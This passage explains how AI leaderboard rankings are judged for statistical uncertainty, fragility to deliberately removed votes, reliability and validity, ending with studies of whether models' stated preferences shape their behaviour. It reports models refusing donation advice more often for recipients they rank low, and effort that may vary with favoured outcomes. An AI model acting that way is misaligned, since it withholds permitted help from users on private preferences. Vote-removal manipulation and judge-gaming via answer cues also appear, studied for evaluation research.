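- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint
- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

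A model's best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's score were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the opposite case.

The table below applies these formulas to the ten models in the Arena-Rank example. The example uses votes that LMArena released in July 2025 and serves only to show the method. If the other models on the full leaderboard were included, some of the rank spreads could extend below tenth place.

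| Raw rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.07 | 1,117.61–1,130.53 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (March) | 1,097.88 | 1,082.00–1,113.77 | 2–6 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1,093.34 | 1,078.44–1,108.25 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1,079.39 | 1,072.86–1,085.92 | 2–9 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o (March) | 1,078.14 | 1,071.33–1,084.94 | 2–9 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (May) | 1,074.80 | 1,064.55–1,085.05 | 2–10 |
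| 7 | DeepSeek R1 (May) | 1,074.48 | 1,067.19–1,081.78 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Grok 3 Preview | 1,071.28 | 1,063.70–1,078.85 | 3–10 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick Experimental | 1,067.21 | 1,059.38–1,075.04 | 4–10 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061.26 | 1,055.31–1,067.22 | 6–10 |

The interval for o3 runs from 1,072.86 to 1,085.92. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower endpoint above 1,085.92, so o3's best rank is 2. Eight of the other models, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, have an upper endpoint above 1,072.86, so o3's worst rank is 9. Five models have a best rank of 2. Chiang and colleagues had earlier used the best rank as the published rank, and by that method the five would all have been in second place.

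The rank spread is wider than it would be if the models were tested in pairs. When two scores are equally precise, their intervals separate only if the difference exceeds 2.77 times its standard error, but the difference is significant in an ordinary test above 1.96. If the errors are independent, the interval for o3's lead over Llama 4 Maverick is 2 to 22 points, so o3 is significantly better, even though the rank spread allows Maverick to rank above it. Testing o3 against each of the other nine models narrows its range of possible ranks from 2 to 9 to 3 to 8.

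The spread is slightly too narrow, however, to guarantee the whole order, because ordering ten models requires a margin of 3.2 standard errors. If ten models were equally good and their scores equally precise, at least one pair of intervals would fail to overlap by chance about 15 percent of the time.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which counts too many pairs as tied. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro could both rank sixth, so their spreads overlap, but the preview's whole score interval lies above Flash's.

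*CoArena* computes a range of ranks for each agent by simulation. It draws a score for each agent from a normal distribution around its estimate, sorts the agents by score, and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of an agent's ranks form its range. In the invented example with five agents, the leader's range was 1 to 2, and it came first in 97.3 percent of draws. Arena's formulas give the same range for the leader but a range one place wider for each of the other four, because they assume that every error goes in the least favorable direction at once. The share of draws in which a model comes first is also useful, and readers can't get it from a range of ranks.

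### A leader that two votes can replace

Intervals describe what random variation would do to a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, studied how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader, if free to choose the most damaging ones. Trying every combination is impossible, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs of votes alone. They used an approximation:

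1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and start with the two closest models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between these models would change without it. A vote has more influence if its result was surprising and if there are few other votes on the models involved.
3. Select the votes that would shrink the gap most, up to a limit such as 1 percent of the data.
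4. Remove them, fit the scores again, and check whether the order has really changed.

The last step rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss a fragile ranking because votes that look harmless individually can matter in combination.

| Votes | Judge | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
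| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. In those votes, one of the two versions had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 reviewed the answers and found the GPT-4 version's answer clearly better both times. Sports rankings can change in the same way, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top-ranked NBA team.

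These counts are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed to remove five of the same 57,477 votes, or reverse the results of three.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is steadier because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. But MT-bench also has only six models, so its leaders may simply be further apart. A test on Chatbot Arena supports the idea that these gaps matter. After removing every vote involving the second-placed model, the researchers had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader. When they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63.

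The share of votes removed is also a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. In the worked matrix, removing 21 of A's 60 wins over B, or 3.5 percent of the 600 votes, would put B first. By this measure the matrix is more robust than MT-bench, although A's lead is barely significant. If a lead is just significant in n direct votes, removing about 1.96/√n of those votes, all wins for the leader, erases it. This is 20 percent of 100 votes but only 0.2 percent of a million. MT-bench's small size therefore explains part of its high percentages, although 92 is also the largest count in the table.

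Rankings from human judges and model judges did not differ consistently in how many votes had to be removed to change them. Changing the leader took more removals with a model judge than with human judges on Chatbot Arena, but fewer on MT-bench. Changing the top three on Chatbot Arena took 29 removals from the human votes and 24 from the model's, the reverse of the pattern for the leader. Two datasets are too few to establish which kind of judge gives steadier rankings.

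### From fragility to unreliability

It is tempting to conclude from two votes in 57,477 that the leaderboard is unreliable. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Removing two votes changes which model comes first.
2. A result that depends on two votes would probably change if other people voted.
3. Readers consult the leaderboard to learn which model other people would prefer.
4. First place therefore tells them little about which model is better.

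The exact refit establishes the first premise, and the third describes the usual purpose of a leaderboard, but the second doesn't follow from the first. The two votes were chosen as the worst case for the leader, and a new sample of voters isn't chosen that way. Random changes affect the ranking far less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of votes, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials for six of the seven sets of votes on language models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that random changes hardly affected the overall order, while deliberately chosen ones did.

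Chatbot Arena's human votes were the exception, and there the second premise is true for another reason: the two leaders were almost exactly tied. Removing a random 1 percent of votes typically moves a score difference by about a tenth of its standard error. The leader kept its place in 77 percent of those trials, and in 97 percent when the researchers removed only 0.1 percent. Both results imply a lead of about 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors, which puts the probability that the leader was really better at about 53 percent. Such a pair is easy to swap under any method, and an interval for the difference would have shown the tie without a search for influential votes.

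The conclusion therefore holds for first place in that dataset but doesn't extend to models that are far apart. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted two models as having switched places only if the lower one rose so far that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing their scores.

Worst-case removal still matters because intervals don't account for votes removed for non-random reasons, such as a filter for suspicious users or a rule about duplicate prompts. Huang and colleagues repeated their search on ranks based on bootstrap intervals, and removing 29 of the Chatbot Arena votes still changed the group of models in first place. An operator can use the list of influential votes to check whether a cleaning rule removes the ones that decide first place. Deleting those votes because they look mistaken would be a poor remedy, since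 the search finds only mistakes that hurt one model.

### Checks to publish with a ranking

Four further checks repeat part of the study and compare the resulting rankings, usually by rank correlation.

| Check | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Repeat run | Asks the same judge the same questions again, with nothing changed |
| Reworded prompt | Asks about the same items in different words with the same meaning |
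| Left-out judge | Removes each judge in turn and computes the ranking from the rest |
| Split halves | Divides the votes into two random halves and ranks the items from each |

Repeat runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make a model's answers repeatable but often doesn't. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts in three runs with identical instructions. The overall score changed by about one point out of 100, but on average 21.2 percent of individual results changed between two runs. One point was enough to change the tested model's rank on a larger leaderboard, where it placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

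Model judges differ widely in how often they change their verdicts when rerun. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four model judges ten times each on answers from ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent, but these changes mostly canceled out, and the models in each top group stayed the same in all ten runs. Even so, between four and six of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small to establish an order, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts, which more repeat runs can't fix.

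A judge that scores high on this check can still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability above 0.95 but a strong position bias. A low score is a clear warning, as in *Street-Level AI* (2025), where one small model's rankings of households from separate runs correlated only weakly with each other.

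The effect of **rewording a prompt** should be measured against repeat runs, because some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9 percent of results differed from those under the standard instructions, only 6.7 percentage points more than in reruns with no change. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6 percent of results, 28.2 points more than reruns did, mostly by producing more ties. Both changes altered more than the wording, so a true paraphrase should have a smaller effect.

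Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked models which of two films they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. They decided in advance that the three rankings had to correlate at more than 0.80 on average. A fourth wording, which asked for a recommendation to a general audience, produced a different ranking. This is a useful control because a ranking that stayed the same when the question asked for something different might not reflect the question.

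**Leaving out a judge** shows whether a panel's ranking depends on one member. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in models' writing, required the ranking made without one judge to have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the full panel's ranking. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.89 and four ranks changed. The test is lenient because the two rankings share all the other judges' verdicts.

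Ranking the models separately for each judge is more demanding. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges compare answers from 4,000 Arena battles among nine models. Kendall's correlation between each judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so the judges reversed between 2 and 15 of the 36 pairs of models. A majority vote of the five judges reversed four pairs, which doesn't show how poorly the worst judge agreed with people.

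**Split halves** estimate a ranking's reliability without new data. The researcher splits the votes in half many times, ranks the models from each half, and averages the correlation r between the two rankings. Because each half has only half the votes, r understates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates that reliability, so a correlation of 0.70 between halves becomes 0.82. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 splits and notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

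Votes on the same prompt should go in the same half, because sharing prompts between the halves will make their results look alike. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which fitted scores to people's choices between chatbot answers with ads in different places, split its data by source item for this reason.

Rankings from two halves of the data agree more when the ranked items are further apart. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the two rankings of the judges correlated at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74 on three tasks, but at about zero on another dataset, where 40 judges were nearly tied.

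One outlier can raise the correlation for a whole list. Given the variances of the ten models in the Arena-Rank table, scores from two halves of the votes should correlate at about 0.87, but at only about 0.69 without Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation can therefore be high even when the order in the middle of the list is unsettled. Ayyagari recommends also publishing how many neighboring positions the data can separate. Among these ten models, an ordinary test separates only one of the nine neighboring pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the model below it.

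## Whether the ranking predicts anything outside the matrix

Repeat runs and split halves test a ranking's *reliability*, or whether the same ranking would come out again. A ranking has *validity* if it orders the items by the property it is meant to measure. Checking validity requires information from outside the matrix, such as an answer key or a record of what a model does when nobody asks it to choose.

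A judge that always picks the longer of two answers would produce an excellent ranking of length, but that ranking would be useless for accuracy unless the more accurate models also happened to write more. The judge's verdicts would never change between runs or answer orders, and its choices on a single prompt couldn't form a cycle, because length puts the answers in one order. If the difference in log length between any two models varied normally across prompts, with the same spread for every pair, the win shares would even fit the Thurstone model exactly. The worked matrix could have come from this judge if A's answers were longer than B's on 60 of 100 prompts, B's longer than C's on 60 of 100, and C's longer than D's on 320 of 400.

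A ranking can be reliable without being valid, but low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a set of scores and any outside measure can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.82 can correlate with accuracy no higher than about 0.91, and scores with a reliability of 0.5 no higher than about 0.71.

A judge with inconsistent verdicts on individual pairs can still produce an accurate ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) examined position bias, transitivity and how well a judge's verdicts on pairs agree with labels from people or from the judge itself. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, these measures correlated only weakly with how well the judge's ranking matched the correct one. Most inconsistencies occur on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake hardly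 affects the order, while the ranking depends mainly on pairs that differ widely in quality. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting a judge's consistency separately for close and distant pairs, and checking the judge against human rankings where possible.

### Rankings by choice and rankings by accuracy

Benchmarks with known answers allow a direct test of validity when the items are language models. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, presented at the ICML conference, ran this test on five of them:

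1. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark's questions in free text, with the options removed from multiple-choice questions.
2. A judge model saw two answers to the same question, without the answer key, and had to say which one it was more confident was correct.
3. A Bradley–Terry fit turned the choices into a ranking.
4. Kendall's correlation compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

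As a baseline, the same judge marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without the answer key. This took one judge query per answer, while the comparisons took about two to five times as many. Each cell below gives the correlation with the accuracy ranking, first for comparisons and then for direct marking.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro (12 models) | GPQA Diamond (10) | SimpleQA (11) | GSM8K (27) | BBH (13) | Mean |
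|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 / −0.09 | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.16 / −0.48 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.03 |
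| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.61 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the comparisons put only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs in the wrong order on every benchmark except SimpleQA. The comparisons were better than direct marking in 15 of the 25 combinations of judge and benchmark, including all five with Phi-4. But direct marking did about as well with the three OpenAI judges, so the comparisons have no general advantage.

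For gpt-oss-20b, the gap between comparison and direct marking was largest on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which it answers only 4.9 percent of questions correctly. It put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order when comparing answers and 38 percent when marking them directly. Phi-4's direct marks put about 74 percent of the pairs in the wrong order because it usually marked "I don't know" as incorrect, while the benchmark's accuracy figure leaves out unattempted questions. Only Gemma did better with direct marking. It marked 91 percent of attempted answers as correct, but its few "incorrect" marks fell mostly on the weakest models.

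Comparisons don't fully make up for a judge's lack of knowledge. With 11 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.23, so the values of 0.16 for Phi-4 and 0.24 for Gemma on SimpleQA are consistent with no relationship.

In about 58 percent of pairs, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, yet a ranking from these pairs alone still correlated with accuracy at 0.68. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this correlation to *echo*, in which a model finishes its answer and then keeps repeating itself. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, GPT-4o never did this, while the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B did it in 97.8 percent of its answers. To test whether echo influences the judge, o3, they added it to one of two answers that had none. The judge chose the first answer 65 percent of the time when neither had echo, 29 percent when the first had it, and 81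 percent when the second had it. When exactly one answer was correct, adding echo made no significant difference.

Some of the agreement with accuracy therefore comes from weak models' tendency to keep writing after they have answered. A developer could train a weak model to stop after its answer, which would remove the cue without making the model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons.

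The models were also easier to rank than those at the top of a leaderboard. They differed widely in ability, and the researchers had removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Putting the removed models back on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82, but most of the 41 models were still far apart. The judges were also told to look for the correct answer, whereas visitors to Arena vote for the answer they prefer.

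### Adding factual accuracy to Arena's ranking

The link between votes and truth is much weaker in Arena's own data. Arena's optional leaderboard of July 2026 combines votes with *factuality*, the correctness of the claims in an answer. Arena draws battles at random, extracts every claim checkable on the web, and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win. Arena checked over 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on its search leaderboard. About 87 percent of the claims in the text battles were true.

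Vote-based and factuality-based scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lose points as factuality gets more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gain or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models lose or stay level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 drop sharply. Arena reports these changes in score but gives no overall count of places gained or lost.

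The combined ranking gives factuality a weight of 25 percent. If two models have no other opponents, each model's combined share is roughly 0.75 times its share of votes plus 0.25 times its average factuality result. In the worked matrix, A has 60 percent of the votes against B, so B would need an average factuality result above 80 percent to overtake A. If A led by only 5 Elo points, B would need an average of only about 52.2 percent. The adjustment can therefore easily reorder closely matched models, but it rarely overturns a large lead in votes.

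This weak correlation doesn't contradict Remeli and Hardt, because factuality and benchmark accuracy are different properties. A benchmark penalizes a model for failing to answer, but Arena's factuality score does not. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false, so a model that refused every request would never lose. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to set the weight to 100 percent, and describes the checks as very pedantic. Many prompts on Arena also ask for something other than facts, so a visitor can have good reasons to prefer the less factual answer. The correlation is good evidence that Arena's ordinary ranking doesn't measure truthfulness, but it doesn't show that the ranking fails to measure what visitors prefer.

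### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

No answer key exists for a model's choices between outcomes, so researchers have to test the ranking against the model's behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes such a test with seven models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, and saving different animals. The researchers fitted utilities separately for each model and kind of outcome. All 28 fits predicted at least 88.9 percent of held-out choices, above the 85 percent minimum they had set. The utilities were also sensible in that saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility.

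The researchers then gave each model four writing tasks: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a technical incident report, and a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote two versions of a text, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two versions in both orders without knowing which outcome each was written for.

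If the rankings reflected something that motivates the models, the texts written for highly ranked outcomes should have been better. The panel judged 8,400 pairs and declared a tie in more than half. In the remaining 3,865, the text for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance.

Four other comparisons used the same tasks and kind of judging:

| First text compared with second | First text won | 95% interval | Model–task combinations with a significant gain |
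|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 | 0 of 28 |
| High-ranked outcome, funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 | 1 of 28 |
| Appeal for maximum effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 | – |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the panel could tell the difference. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference to the main result. Programming problems also showed no sign of an effect, with success rates of 57.7 percent with a high-ranked outcome, 59.5 percent with a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent with none.

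The overall average is stronger evidence than the absence of significant results in the 28 individual tests. Each combination of model and task had about 138 decisive pairs, so after correction for 28 tests, a win rate had to reach about 63 percent to be significant. The tests would usually have missed a true win rate of 55 percent in one model. The interval for the overall average excludes win rates above 53.6 percent, so any average effect is much smaller than the effect of calling the writer "world-class".

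### Answers without a motive, or a test that was too weak

These results may mean that the matrix records how a model answers a certain kind of question, and that the answers don't correspond to any motive. The researchers favor this view and conclude that such preferences don't act as incentives. The models may instead have such motives, but the test was too weak to show them. A model may not believe the sponsor is real, or its training to be helpful may lead it to write equally well whatever is at stake.

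Other behavior gives a mixed picture. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models choose between 72 possible recipients of donations and compared the resulting rankings with what the models did in separate conversations:

- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the ranking from the models' advice correlated with their preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. This is almost the same question asked twice. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.91.
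- **Refusals.** The models refused to give donation advice more often when it concerned recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.
- **Accuracy.** The models answered reading questions in a contest whose prize would go to one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better for recipients they ranked high, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. The largest reported gain was from 88.9 to 89.5 percent.
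- **Longer tasks.** No model did significantly better or worse on research and cybersecurity tasks, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

Nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences, so the refusals suggest that the matrix records more than answers to one question. But a model with no goal can also refuse because it has learned to associate a controversial organization with caution. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect such associations.

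Even a model's other choices can be hard to predict from its answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. *Mind the Gap* put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved Claude models' choices further away.

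The two interpretations of the writing experiment predict different results for further tests:

| Change to the experiment | If the matrix records only answers | If the test was too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Many more pairs of texts | The win rate stays at 50% | It settles slightly above 50% |
| Only the most extreme outcomes | No change | The win rate rises |
| More believable stakes | No change | The win rate rises |
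| Models with less training to be helpful | No change | The win rate rises |

The existing data partly cover the second row. Across all pairs, a larger gap in utility did not significantly raise the win rate. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 percent, but the rates in the other tenths followed no pattern. A new experiment using only pairs with gaps that large could show whether their higher rate was due to chance.

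The evidence so far suggests that these rankings have little or no influence on how well the seven models write. It is weaker for other models and other behavior, especially when there are trade-offs. The writing experiment had none, because a model could do its best for every sponsor. A harder test would require a model to write two texts in one reply, each tied to a different outcome, with a word limit too tight for both. If the preferred outcome's text were consistently longer and better, and swapping the outcomes moved the advantage to the other text, the ranking would have predicted how the model divides its work when no one asks it to choose.
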